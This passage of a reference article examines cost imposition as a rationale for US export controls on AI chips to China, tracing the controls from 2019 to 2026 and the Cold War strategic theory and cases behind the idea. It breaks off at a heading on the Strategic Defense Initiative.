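# Cost imposition as a rationale for AI chip export controls

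## What are chip export controls meant to do?

An export control is a government rule that forbids selling certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Since 2019 the United States has used such rules to limit China's access to advanced computer chips, especially those used to train and run artificial intelligence, and to the machines that make them. People usually judge the controls by whether China ends up with the technology. The controls can also push China into spending money, engineers and factory space on replacing what it can no longer buy, and some strategists count that diversion as a gain in itself. They call this cost imposition, which means making a rival spend more, or spend less efficiently, to reach its goals, at a smaller cost to oneself. The idea comes from American defence planning against the Soviet Union.

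Whether cost imposition is a good reason for chip controls depends partly on what the controls are for, and American officials have given more than one answer.

### The chips and the machines behind them

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Most of these calculations can be done at the same time. An AI chip is essentially a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, which makes it far faster at this work than an ordinary processor with a few powerful units. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, an American company that began by making graphics chips for computer games. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, sells a rival line called Ascend. The industry uses the word "compute" for the amount of calculation available to train and run models.

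An AI chip's arithmetic units sit idle if data reaches them too slowly, and ordinary memory is too slow. Makers of high-bandwidth memory get around this by stacking memory chips and mounting the stack beside the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and supply has not kept up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

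A lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating that records the pattern. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers until each chip on the wafer holds billions of transistors. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Most advanced factories use deep ultraviolet light for much of the work and extreme ultraviolet light for the finest layers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells extreme ultraviolet machines.

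Each of these steps relies on decades of accumulated know-how, and a new factory costs billions before it sells a chip, so few firms survive at the leading edge. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. This concentration makes the controls possible. Alan Estevez ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden. In October 2022, he told the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that stopping an American firm from shipping something ubiquitous achieves nothing (CNAS transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). He said that about eleven of the tools his office had just restricted had no foreign competitor, but that ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron could develop equivalents in time.

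### From Huawei to rented chips

The US controls began with Huawei, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2019. Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list. A year later, the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), claimed authority over any firm in any country that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule, and it recurs through most of the later history in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

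On 7 October 2022 BIS went from restricting sales to a company to restricting sales to a country. It limited the sale to China of the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers, wherever they were made, and of the tools for making advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant 14 nanometres or below (the number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means newer). Memory chips had separate thresholds. BIS also barred Americans from helping to run advanced Chinese production lines without a licence, and cut off components that China might use to build its own chipmaking tools. For Chinese-owned factories it set a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse licences by default. The rule did not cover older chips, such as those in washing machines and airbags.

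Nvidia got around the limit by slowing the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. In October 2023 BIS switched to limits on total processing performance, which is roughly operations per second weighted by the precision of the numbers, and on that figure per unit of chip area. The new limits covered both chips. Nvidia then released the H20, which had fewer cores but fast memory and was better suited to running models than training them. Under the 2023 rules, a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country has also needed a licence since that November, much as its parent does. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Over the same period Washington negotiated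 with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking tools with its own, though differences remain.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls on all of China to cover high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and added 140 more Chinese organisations to the Entity List. A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for AI chips that covered most of the world.

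President Trump's second administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In July it dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets, so by then it was also using the controls to bargain. It had also required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, and in August it granted one in return for 15% of the proceeds.

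The larger change came in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 by BIS's measure. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, moved chips of this class from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and the exporter must certify that these shipments will not delay American orders. The chips therefore travel from TSMC in Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff and an independent laboratory tests them, before they may go on to China.

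Most of the licensed H200s never reached their Chinese buyers. The US government approved ten buyers, but the Chinese government, which wants its companies to rely less on American technology, withheld approval for large-scale imports. In November 2026 some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its interim chief executive then told investors that shipments had stopped, without giving a reason.

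The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example by buying time in a Malaysian data centre to train a model. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, a small installation by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,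 Brazil and Thailand.

The position in December 2026 is therefore as follows.

| What is for sale | How the United States treats it |
|---|---|
| AI chips above the H200 class, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, to China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| H200-class and weaker controlled chips, to China | Licence needed; case-by-case review with conditions; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Controlled AI chips to Chinese companies' units in other countries | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
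| Controlled AI chips for data centres abroad that rent significant compute to Chinese companies | Licence needed since 19 November 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory and tools for advanced chips | Licence needed |
| Older generations of chips and much of the equipment for them | Largely open, except to listed organisations |

The United States may tighten the controls further. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said in late November that Washington would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026) reports the remark alongside the Chinese Commerce Ministry's objection to the remote-access rule. In July, members of Congress moved to add three more measures to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act,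 the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this a new escalation.

### Four aims that officials run together

Suppose BIS refuses a licence for a shipment of Blackwell chips to China. If China never gets anything as good, the refusal has achieved denial. If Huawei matches the chip three years later, it has achieved delay. If China also spends heavily on factories it would not otherwise have built, and gets chips that are worse and more expensive than the ones it wanted to buy, the refusal has achieved cost imposition. The refusal works against another aim, dependence, which means keeping Chinese companies on American products so that they have less reason to build their own and the US can still cut off their supply later.

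One event can serve several of these aims, so they are easy to confuse, but whether the policy has worked can depend on which aim is used to judge it. If a Chinese factory makes good AI chips at a ruinous cost, denial has failed, but on some accounts cost imposition has succeeded. If a warehouse in Hong Kong is full of unsold H200s, that is a setback for dependence but a good result for denial.

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, gave the plainest official statement of denial as a goal in a December 2023 interview, when she said the chip controls aimed to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models". Taken literally, this is a demanding goal, because a single frontier model from a Chinese lab would count as failure. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* describes the confusion her statement caused among companies, which had by then spent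 five years trying to work out the goal.

Delay has had more official backing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of it in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October rules. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. A lead allows for China to keep advancing, and Sullivan did not say that China would never reach the same level, so his goal was closer to delay than to denial, despite how the phrase sounds. Estevez described the aim more modestly a month later, telling the CNAS audience that the United States was now "just trying to keep ahead" and that "we've slowed them down enough" for the present. Asked whether the limit on chips would rise as technology advanced, he said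 that it was a floor and that he expected to keep it there. A fixed limit widens the gap every year, because American customers can buy newer chips and Chinese customers may not. Officials relaxed the limit in January 2026, when they agreed to consider sales of the H200, a stronger chip than those the 2022 rules had blocked.

Dependence on American technology appears mostly in arguments for selling chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people who want looser controls argue that sales could increase Chinese companies' reliance on American firms, while opponents reply that sales would fill gaps that China cannot yet fill for itself. In his statement to senators, Nvidia's chief executive holds more broadly that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang, 2026). Nvidia earns money from such sales, so the claim needs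 independent support. The government partly supports it. When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule, it said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes, though the rule closed off one way for Chinese companies to use that technology.

The remaining rationale is cost imposition. The best official statement of it is in the same speech by Sullivan, a few lines after the passage about the lead. Sullivan said that the sweeping technology restrictions the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier that year had inflicted "tremendous costs" and forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be more than a preventative tool. If robust and lasting, they could be a new strategic asset "to impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, degrade their battlefield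 capabilities.

It is reasonable to infer from Sullivan's remark that cost imposition was part of the thinking behind the October rules, though the remark is limited evidence. He was the president's national security adviser, speaking about technology competition, and he made the remark directly after calling for a larger lead in chips. But he referred to "adversaries" and did not name China in the passage. His example was Russia, which was at war and had lost access to foreign parts, and the harm he described was worse weapons. He did not argue that Russia had wasted money on a chip industry of its own, which is the kind of harm that matters most in the Chinese case.

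Estevez, the official who ran those rules, would not go that far. He told the CNAS audience that the controls were "purely about national security" and had nothing to do with the "economic destruction of China". When a reporter asked whether they were really about "maximizing pain", he replied that he had threats to deal with and that changing China's behaviour was not his job. But he had opened the event by saying that his review of China policy would end when the Chinese changed their behaviour, and he later called export controls a way to "help shape behavior". John Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, asked whether he weighed the damage to China's wider economy, and Estevez said that national security would trump it. He treated economic harm to China as an acceptable side effect.

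BIS gives similar purposes in the rules themselves. In the preamble to a 2024 rule, it wrote that it had acted in October 2022 in response to the security risks of AI, and it listed electronic warfare, signals intelligence and mass surveillance among AI's uses. BIS wrote that the conditions in the January 2026 rule should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a much looser standard than Sullivan's. The November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the earlier ones. The Congressional Research Service lists the government's stated goals as restricting China's access, sustaining American leadership and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. Making China spend more is not on the list, and no administration has formally adopted it as the test of whether the controls work.

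Estevez brought up Chinese spending once, when Bateman asked whether the controls might push China to build its own industry faster. "They're putting a lot of money into this," Estevez said, adding that he would not discount Chinese ingenuity and that the ban on toolmaking components was partly meant to slow the effort. He described the spending as a danger, though a supporter of cost imposition might have welcomed it.

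## How is cost imposition supposed to work?

Most of the writing on cost imposition is about when a country benefits from making a rival spend more. American strategists developed the idea between the 1960s and the end of the Cold War, with Soviet forces in mind. They usually pictured one country, the initiator, fielding a new weapon and its rival paying to counter it. With export controls, the initiator withholds a product instead, but it still has to judge how much it gains from the rival's extra costs.

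### When a rival's cost is a gain

In the mid-1960s some American defence analysts advised that a country choosing a weapon should weigh its own costs against the costs it would force on its enemy. The economist Frederic Scherer wrote that he could see the logic of this only if the enemy had a fixed defence budget, which he thought recent history did not support, or if the two sides were trying to ruin each other economically, which he doubted was wise for the United States.

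Suppose a country spends 100 on its armed forces, and an opponent makes it spend 20 more on air defence. If its military budget is fixed, the 20 comes out of tanks or missiles, and the opponent faces fewer of them. If the budget can grow, the government can raise taxes and keep every tank. The opponent has then made the country's citizens poorer but gained nothing militarily.

The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling set out to defend the analysts against Scherer in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), but came to think the principle was not simple. It does hold in a zero-sum contest, where one side's loss is always the other's gain. Schelling imagined twelve separate contests that draw on one pool of resources. If a planner in one of them forces the enemy to use more fuel there, the enemy has less for the other eleven. The planner can use the cost of that fuel to the enemy to measure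 the benefit in those contests without studying them.

People misuse the shortcut even there. Someone asked Schelling whether he would pay $100 for a vest to stop a five-cent bullet, as if the price ratio were a reason not to. He would if he treasured his life. The comparison should matter to the person buying the bullet, who has wasted the money if vests are cheap and made a splendid investment if they are expensive.

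Counting a rival's costs as one's own gains fails when a contest is not zero-sum, and Schelling thought nearly all real rivalries, including wars, were not. One problem, similar to Scherer's, is that the rival may pass the cost to people outside the contest. If a fuel shortage leaves households cold but the army drives as much as before, the side that imposed the shortage has made no military gain.

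Schelling's larger objection survives even if the rival's budget is fixed. The initiator cares about which forces the rival buys in response, and the rival's bill is a poor guide to that. He showed this with invented prices. A rival plans to buy 100 partly protected missiles at $1 each. It expects an attack to destroy half of them, and it wants 50 to survive so that it can strike back. The initiator then develops a device that would destroy three-quarters. The rival can get back to 50 survivors in several ways:

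| The rival's force | Total cost | Missiles it could use in a surprise attack | Missiles left if it is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, before the device: 100 partly protected missiles | $100 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 partly protected missiles | $200 | 200 | 50 |
| 50 fully protected missiles at $2.20 | $110 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 poorly protected missiles at $0.53 | $106 | 200 | 50 |

An initiator that fears a surprise attack should hope the rival buys the 50 fully protected missiles. That response halves the force the initiator fears, though it costs the rival only $10 more than the original plan. The response that costs the rival most, an extra $100, doubles that force, so the initiator benefits only if the rival took the money from something the initiator feared even more. Small price changes can also change which missiles the rival buys. If poorly protected missiles cost $0.53, the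 rival buys 200 of them, but at $0.57 it buys the 50 protected ones. The choice makes little difference to the rival, but the initiator faces four times as many missiles at the lower price.

Schelling concluded that an initiator cannot reliably judge its own gain from how much a rival's costs change, or even from whether they rise or fall. Two measures that raise the rival's costs equally can have unrelated effects on the initiator, so no fixed formula can convert the rival's costs into the initiator's gain. The initiator has to work out what the rival will do.

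If the aim is to divert the rival's resources, the initiator wants defence to be cheap enough that the rival thinks it worthwhile, but expensive enough to draw resources from elsewhere. Schelling's historical example was the bombing of Germany in the Second World War. The economist Burton Klein had found that air defence at its peak took up to a third of German military production. Germany was fighting on several fronts with little to spare, so its situation came close to Scherer's condition of a fixed budget.

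### Marshall's long competition

Andrew Marshall came to the subject from the study of how organisations behave. In 1968 he became director of strategic studies at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and he had followed Harvard Business School's work on company strategy. Economists and business planners continued to approach the arms competition differently, and *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) still described them as separate schools.

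Marshall set out his approach in an April 1972 RAND report, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. He expected the nuclear arms race to continue whatever the arms control talks produced. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in the size of its strategic forces, and American planners could no longer try to lead in every technology they thought important. He wanted them to ask where the United States had an advantage and steer the competition there. He thought the United States could probably push the Soviet Union into spending more in some areas, diverting resources from uses that threatened the United States more.

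This argument has the same structure as Scherer's exception. Marshall assumed that each side's resources were fixed over short periods, so a rouble spent on one thing could not be spent on another. He also doubted the common view that each side's forces closely tracked the other's. He reported that the more serious classified studies showed slower and more complicated interactions. This makes cost imposition harder, because it is difficult to provoke a rival into a particular expense if its decisions mostly follow its own internal politics.

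Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, turned Marshall's approach into a programme. In February 1986 he announced that "competitive strategies" would be a major theme of the Defense Department for the rest of the administration. Andre's review of the programme for the Pentagon, *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (1990), traced the decision largely to Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had worked with Marshall at RAND. A council of senior officials, chaired by the secretary, met six times between May 1987 and September 1988. Its planners looked for lasting American strengths that matched lasting Soviet weaknesses, and tried to think 15 to 20 years ahead. For each idea they were supposed to work through at least an American move, a Soviet response and an American reply. One of the programme's stated assumptions was that both sides had limited defence resources,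 the point Scherer had disputed.

The Pentagon listed six ways of gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. One was imposing costs, which meant only making obsolete the equipment that the Soviet Union already owned. Another was getting it to divert resources to less threatening forces. The other four were encouraging it to keep forces that were easy to defeat, building up areas of lasting American superiority, surprising it with new capabilities, and making it doubt its own plans. People who now speak of imposing costs on China through chip controls usually mean diversion as much as obsolescence. Andre adds in *Competitive Strategies*, a later chapter on weapons proliferation, that the approach works best against a rival whose reactions are reasonably predictable, and that the best strategies draw on what the rival is already inclined to do.

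Weinberger's successor, Frank Carlucci, wrote in his annual report of January 1989 that the programme's objective was "not to bankrupt the Soviet Union or undermine its economy". He said the Pentagon wanted to get the most from its own resources and to influence how the Soviets allocated theirs, so as to reduce the threat (quoted in Ekman 2014, *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*). Carlucci had diplomatic reasons to say this, since he was speaking in public while relations with Moscow were improving. But his statement agrees with Marshall's 1972 reasoning, which was about what the Soviets spent money on.

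Andrew May of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that Marshall ran for decades, is also wary of the bankruptcy story. In an interview in Manea (2014), *The Art of Tailoring Competitive Strategies*, he spoke of "the way we supposedly bankrupted the Soviet Union" and advised counting a rival's attention, time and good people as well as its money. He thought it more efficient to encourage something the rival was already doing to its own disadvantage than to try to drive up its spending from scratch. This advice is sensible, but it makes the results hard to measure, because a strategist who follows it picks areas where the rival would have spent heavily anyway.

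The programme produced few results to measure. Andre found that the council never recommended, and the secretary never made, a decision that directly concerned the long-term competition with the Soviet Union. By January 1989 the initiative had more or less stopped. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* (1989), the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that civilian planners would use it to overrule the services' choice of weapons. The Pentagon estimated that the weapons the initiative favoured for Europe would cost $20 billion to $25 billion a year more than planned budgets allowed. Sceptics said Soviet forces could defeat some of them with decoys or smoke, in which case the initiator would have borne most of the cost. Marshall conceded that officials who had thought along these lines in earlier decades had done little detailed analysis, beyond perhaps some rough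 estimates of the cost exchange.

### Moves, tests and conditions

Later writers tried to supply the missing method. Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, sorts peacetime strategies into four families, which a country can combine:

- **Denial** convinces the rival's leaders that they cannot achieve their political aims by force. Taiwan could do this by hardening itself against Chinese coercion.
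- **Cost imposition** convinces them that they could achieve their aims only at a prohibitive price, or draws them into wasteful or less threatening activities.
- **Attacking the rival's strategy** leads it into self-defeating behaviour or shakes its confidence in its plans. Mahnken's example is AirLand Battle, an American doctrine of the 1970s and 1980s that played on Soviet commanders' need to choreograph their operations.
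- **Attacking the rival's political system** exploits the factions within it, as American plans for missile defence may have done in Moscow.

Mahnken uses "denial" to mean reducing a rival's confidence that it can win, rather than its access to technology. A chip control could keep the technology out of China without making Chinese leaders less confident that they could win a war.

For planning, Mahnken reduces a competition to three moves. The initiator acts with some idea of how the rival may have to respond. The rival's response reveals something about its priorities. The initiator then takes a counter-action that makes use of that response. The October 2022 chip rules followed this logic to some extent, since the ban on components for Chinese toolmakers was partly a counter-action taken in advance. Mahnken also reminds planners that a rival is a collection of bureaucracies with their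 own habits and preferences, and that it will respond at unexpected times and in unexpected ways.

He proposes three tests of whether a strategy is working. A strategy passes the cost test if the rival's costs are out of proportion to what the initiator spent, and large enough to change the rival's decisions. It passes the options test if the initiator has more choices than before and the rival has fewer, especially fewer dangerous ones. It passes the initiative test if the initiator sets the pace and the rival has to react. Only the cost test produces a number, and the tests can give conflicting results. For example, when Beijing held back imports of Nvidia's H200 in 2026, Washington had to react, whatever the controls had cost China by then.

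Kenneth Ekman, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the Brookings Institution, asked when a country should attempt cost imposition at all. Ekman sets several conditions:

- The rival must believe it is competing in the area the initiator has chosen. If it does not, it will ignore the move, and only the initiator will have paid.
- The risk of war must be low. A sudden, severe disadvantage could push the rival into fighting, and research on arms races suggests that the danger is greatest at the start.
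- The rival must be unlikely to answer with a technological breakthrough that leaves the initiator behind. This is harder to judge when the rival is secretive.
- The policy must be able to keep its support for 15 to 20 years, through budget cuts and changes of government.
- Allies whose help the policy needs must be reliable, and the costs must not fall back on them.

The chip controls easily meet the first of these conditions, since China's government treats chips as a contest with the United States. They meet the condition of lasting support less well, since Washington has both tightened and loosened them. A breakthrough is the most serious of the listed risks, because a Chinese chip industry that no longer needed foreign suppliers would count as one.

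Ekman also suggested getting around the budget problem with an arms control agreement that capped each side's military spending, so that any money the rival spent on one thing would have to come from another. He offered this as an answer to Schelling, but it mainly addresses Scherer's argument, because in Schelling's own models the initiator can come out worse even when the rival's budget is fixed. No agreement caps what China spends on chips.

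### Net imposed cost and the cost-exchange ratio

Ekman complained that people who recommend cost imposition rarely explain how to measure its success. One of his examples was HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. Some historians credit Britain with imposing heavy costs on Germany before the First World War by building it. But Britain had the largest fleet, so it also had the most ships to replace. It retired 150 of them, and the new ones cost up to 30% more than the previous class. At least one assessment found that the two countries devoted equivalent resources to modernising their navies. What Germany gave up may have mattered more than how much it spent. Ekman notes that its earlier choice to build a large fleet left it with two fewer army corps, which might have made a difference in the trenches.

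Batt, Blatchford and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions*, estimate what a rival would have to spend to become as effective in a future campaign as it was before the initiator acted. They divide that by what the action cost the initiator, and consider the action viable if the ratio is above 1. Counting all of the rival's spending as a loss makes sense here because it only returns the rival to where it started. But a chip factory built in response to export controls may also give the rival something it did not have before, such as trained engineers or a supply that no foreign government can cut off, and a fair estimate of the rival's loss has to subtract the value of those gains.

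The following bookkeeping does so. It is this reference's own, and none of the writers above uses it:

**Net imposed cost** = (what the rival spends − what it would have spent without the measure) − the value to the rival of what the extra spending bought

**Cost-exchange ratio** = net imposed cost ÷ what the measure cost the initiator

Suppose a measure costs the initiator 10, and the rival's spending rises from 50 to 80. Without the measure, the rival's spending might have stayed at 50, or it might have risen to 75 because the rival had already planned to expand. In both cases, suppose the extra spending buys things worth 40% of their price to the rival.

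| | Rival would have spent 50 | Rival would have spent 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual spending | 80 | 80 |
| Extra spending caused by the measure | 30 | 5 |
| Value to the rival of what it bought | 12 | 2 |
| Net imposed cost | 18 | 3 |
| Cost to the initiator | 10 | 10 |
| Cost-exchange ratio | 1.8 | 0.3 |

An outside observer would see the same rise from 50 to 80 in both cases, but the rival loses nearly twice what the initiator paid in one and less than a third of it in the other. The difference comes entirely from what the rival would have done without the measure, which nobody can observe directly. With these figures, the rival loses less than the initiator paid once the rival's planned spending passes about 63.

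The value of what the rival bought matters almost as much. If the rival would have spent 50 anyway, and the extra 30 buys things worth 20 to it, the ratio is 1. If the extra 30 buys things worth 35, the ratio is −0.5 and the measure has left the rival better off. This could happen if the measure pushed the rival's government into a worthwhile investment that it had been putting off. The market price of the goods may also understate their value. A country that has just lost a foreign supplier may reasonably pay extra for a domestic one, so an export control can raise the value of the factories it provokes the rival to build.

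The formula doesn't account for a rival that gives up instead of buying a substitute. If substitutes for Nvidia's chips were so expensive that Chinese companies did without, their extra spending and the net imposed cost would both be zero, even though the control had denied them a great deal. The formula also does not resolve Schelling's objection, because a ratio of 1.8 measures the rival's loss, and the initiator gains from that loss only if the rival would otherwise have spent the money on something the initiator feared.

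Both sides' costs have to be in the same units to be compared, and Schelling saw no reason why market exchange rates or shares of national income should be the right ones. Ekman thought the size of each economy mattered more than the raw sums. The United States could accept an unfavorable cost ratio against North Korea indefinitely because it can outspend North Korea. He expected the US advantage over China to shrink as Chinese military budgets grew.

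## Did cost imposition work in the arms race with the Soviet Union?

People who recommend cost imposition usually point to the Cold War. In their account, American bombers made the Soviet Union build an enormous air defence, American submarines drove its navy back towards its own coast, and President Reagan's missile defence programme confronted it with a race it could not afford. Each of these counts as a success only if the Soviet Union spent money that it would not have spent anyway, and more of it than the United States spent to bring that about, and few people who cite the cases have tried to show either.

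### Bombers against air defence

The bomber case is the most famous. In January 1966 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, cited the costs that bombers imposed on the Soviet Union as part of his reason for buying them. The Soviet Union built vast air defences. Ekman lists more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many of them useful only for intercepting bombers. In his annual report of January 1987, Weinberger put Soviet spending on the missiles alone at $120 billion.

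Ekman, who had analysed aircraft programmes for the Pentagon's cost assessment office, noticed that people who tell this story seldom mention how much the United States spent. He added up the purchase prices of its bombers and refuelling tankers, from the early Cold War B-47 to the stealthy B-2, and got a total of about $128 billion in 1987 dollars, which he used for comparison with Weinberger's figure.

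| | Soviet side | American side |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | $120 billion | $128 billion |
| What it covers | Surface-to-air missiles | First purchase of bombers and tankers |
| What it leaves out | Interceptor aircraft, guns, radars, and the pay of the people who ran them | Later modernisation, crews, bases and operations |

Taken at face value, the figures put Soviet spending at about 94 cents for every American dollar, which would make the case a slight failure. But both figures are far too low, and nobody knows which is further off. Ekman therefore called the case only a "qualified success", conditional on better accounting. That qualification is easy to miss in Ekman (2015), *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, a condensed version of the same study, which gives the Soviet figure of $120 billion without the American figure of $128 billion.

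Even complete totals would not show whether cost imposition worked, because both countries would have spent some of this money anyway. The United States bought bombers mainly to deter a nuclear attack. If it would have bought nearly all of them for that purpose alone, provoking the Soviet response cost it almost nothing extra, which strengthens the case for cost imposition. Soviet spending that would have happened anyway weakens the case. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union spent $240 billion in total and the United States $200 billion, and that the United States would have spent half of its total regardless. If the Soviet Union would have spent a third of its total regardless, the extra spending was $160 billion against $100 billion, a ratio of 1.6. If it would have spent two-thirds regardless, the ratio falls to 0.8. Subtracting what the air defences were worth to the Soviet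 Union would lower both ratios.

Ekman concedes that the Soviet Union might have spent the money whatever the Americans did, because its air defence command was powerful and had interests of its own. *Soviet Strategic Air Defense* (Quinlivan, 1989) traces how the command developed. By 1945 the British and Americans had shown what long-range bombers could do to cities, and the Americans had the atomic bomb. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, remembered the country in those years as "literally a great big target range for American bombers". Stalin took air defence away from the artillery, and it officially became a separate service in 1954. The service had its own deputy commander for armaments, who could probably order aircraft to his own specification, and from 1959 it bought interceptors that the rest of the air force did not use.

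By the late 1980s the Soviet air defence force had more than half a million men and over 2,000 interceptors, about six for every American strategic bomber. Western analysts had long thought this absurd because, without a defence against missiles, the interceptors would be protecting the rubble left by a missile attack. Quinlivan observes that much of this criticism had been equally valid in earlier years, when the service kept its forces and received large sums for new weapons.

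This history supports the rival explanation, though not completely. The Soviet Union created the service because it feared American bombers, so in a loose sense the United States did cause much of the spending. The service's purchases also followed changes in American aircraft. It moved from guns and day fighters to missiles as bombers flew higher, then to new radars and missiles after bombers began to fly low. The service also lost some disputes in Moscow, as in 1978, when the chief of the General Staff moved almost half of its forces to the regional military districts.

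Defending against an American bomber fleet of some kind probably did cost the Soviet Union a great deal. But a strategist deciding whether to buy one more type of bomber needs to know how much more the Soviet Union would spend in response, and the historical record doesn't show that. Mahnken wrote that nobody had made a detailed case study of the contest, particularly one using Russian sources. Historians have since used Russian accounts to study how the Soviet Union built its early air defences, but they still lack accurate figures for Soviet budgets.

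The Soviet Union also gained militarily from its spending on air defense. Quinlivan judged that its newest systems could finally engage low-flying bombers, and that the air defense service had become more important to Soviet plans for a conventional war. These improvements would have made a war in Europe more dangerous for NATO pilots. The next American move, stealth, might not have forced the Soviet Union to spend much more right away. According to RAND's *Soviet strategic air defense*, a summary of Quinlivan's paper, research into countering stealthy aircraft would not necessarily be expensive, and the larger costs would come only if the Soviet Union decided to buy the results.

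### Submarines

Weinberger also claimed a success in anti-submarine warfare. Submerged submarines are detected mainly by their noise, and for most of the Cold War American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones and better at listening. Owen Cote's history *The Third Battle* describes how the US Navy collected the sound patterns of each Soviet class and of individual boats. Seabed microphones picked up passing submarines, and patrol aircraft or American submarines then closed in on them. In the late 1960s, Soviet missile submarines had to cross these listening barriers to get within range of the United States, and an American submarine sometimes followed one for its entire patrol.

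Weinberger argued that by investing further in this lead, the United States had drawn "disproportionate expenditures" from the Soviet Union, which was trying to protect its submarines, and had led the Soviet navy to design its fleet to defend waters near home instead of threatening the American coast. The second effect is diversion, the result Marshall had wanted, and it could be a gain even if Soviet spending had not risen. The claim about spending is harder to assess. Ekman repeats it but gives no total for either side, and the American effort was also expensive. It included a new class of submarine, a fleet of patrol aircraft and, between 1960 and 1967, 62 escort ships.

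The Soviet response also created new problems for the United States. In the 1970s the Soviet navy deployed Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach American cities from Arctic waters, so the submarines no longer had to cross the barriers. Cote counts them as a challenge to the seabed microphones, the aircraft and the American submarines. The Soviet Union paid more, but the United States may have ended up worse off, which is close to Schelling's warning about the 100 missiles.

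American planners tried to take advantage of the new arrangement. Stefanick (1986) examined plans to threaten Soviet missile submarines in a war, partly to tie down the Soviet attack submarines that would otherwise hunt Western ships. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, found that American officials often said the Soviet Union expected such attacks and was ready to defend against them, as the plans required.

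But the Soviet fleet might have stayed near home to some extent whatever American submarines could do. In CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, Dismukes describes the Soviet navy's basic stance as defensive throughout its seventy years. He also points out that in January 1986 the US Navy announced its plan to hunt missile submarines under the Arctic ice, at about the time the Soviet Union was acquiring the Akula, an attack submarine quiet enough to make the mission much harder, and perhaps impossible once there were enough of them.

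Soviet writing on anti-submarine warfare gives another reason for caution. McConnell (1985), in *A Possible Change in Soviet Views on the Prospects for Anti-Submarine Warfare*, found that from the early 1970s Soviet authors had stressed how well submarines could hide, and had treated the falling cost-effectiveness of hunting them as a law of military development. On that view, the side that invested in hunting submarines would be wasting its money. McConnell thought the emphasis shifted in the summer of 1982. For a decade before that, Soviet theorists did not write as though American anti-submarine forces were winning a contest of costs, though Soviet admirals may have privately feared that they were.

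### The Strategic Defense Initiative

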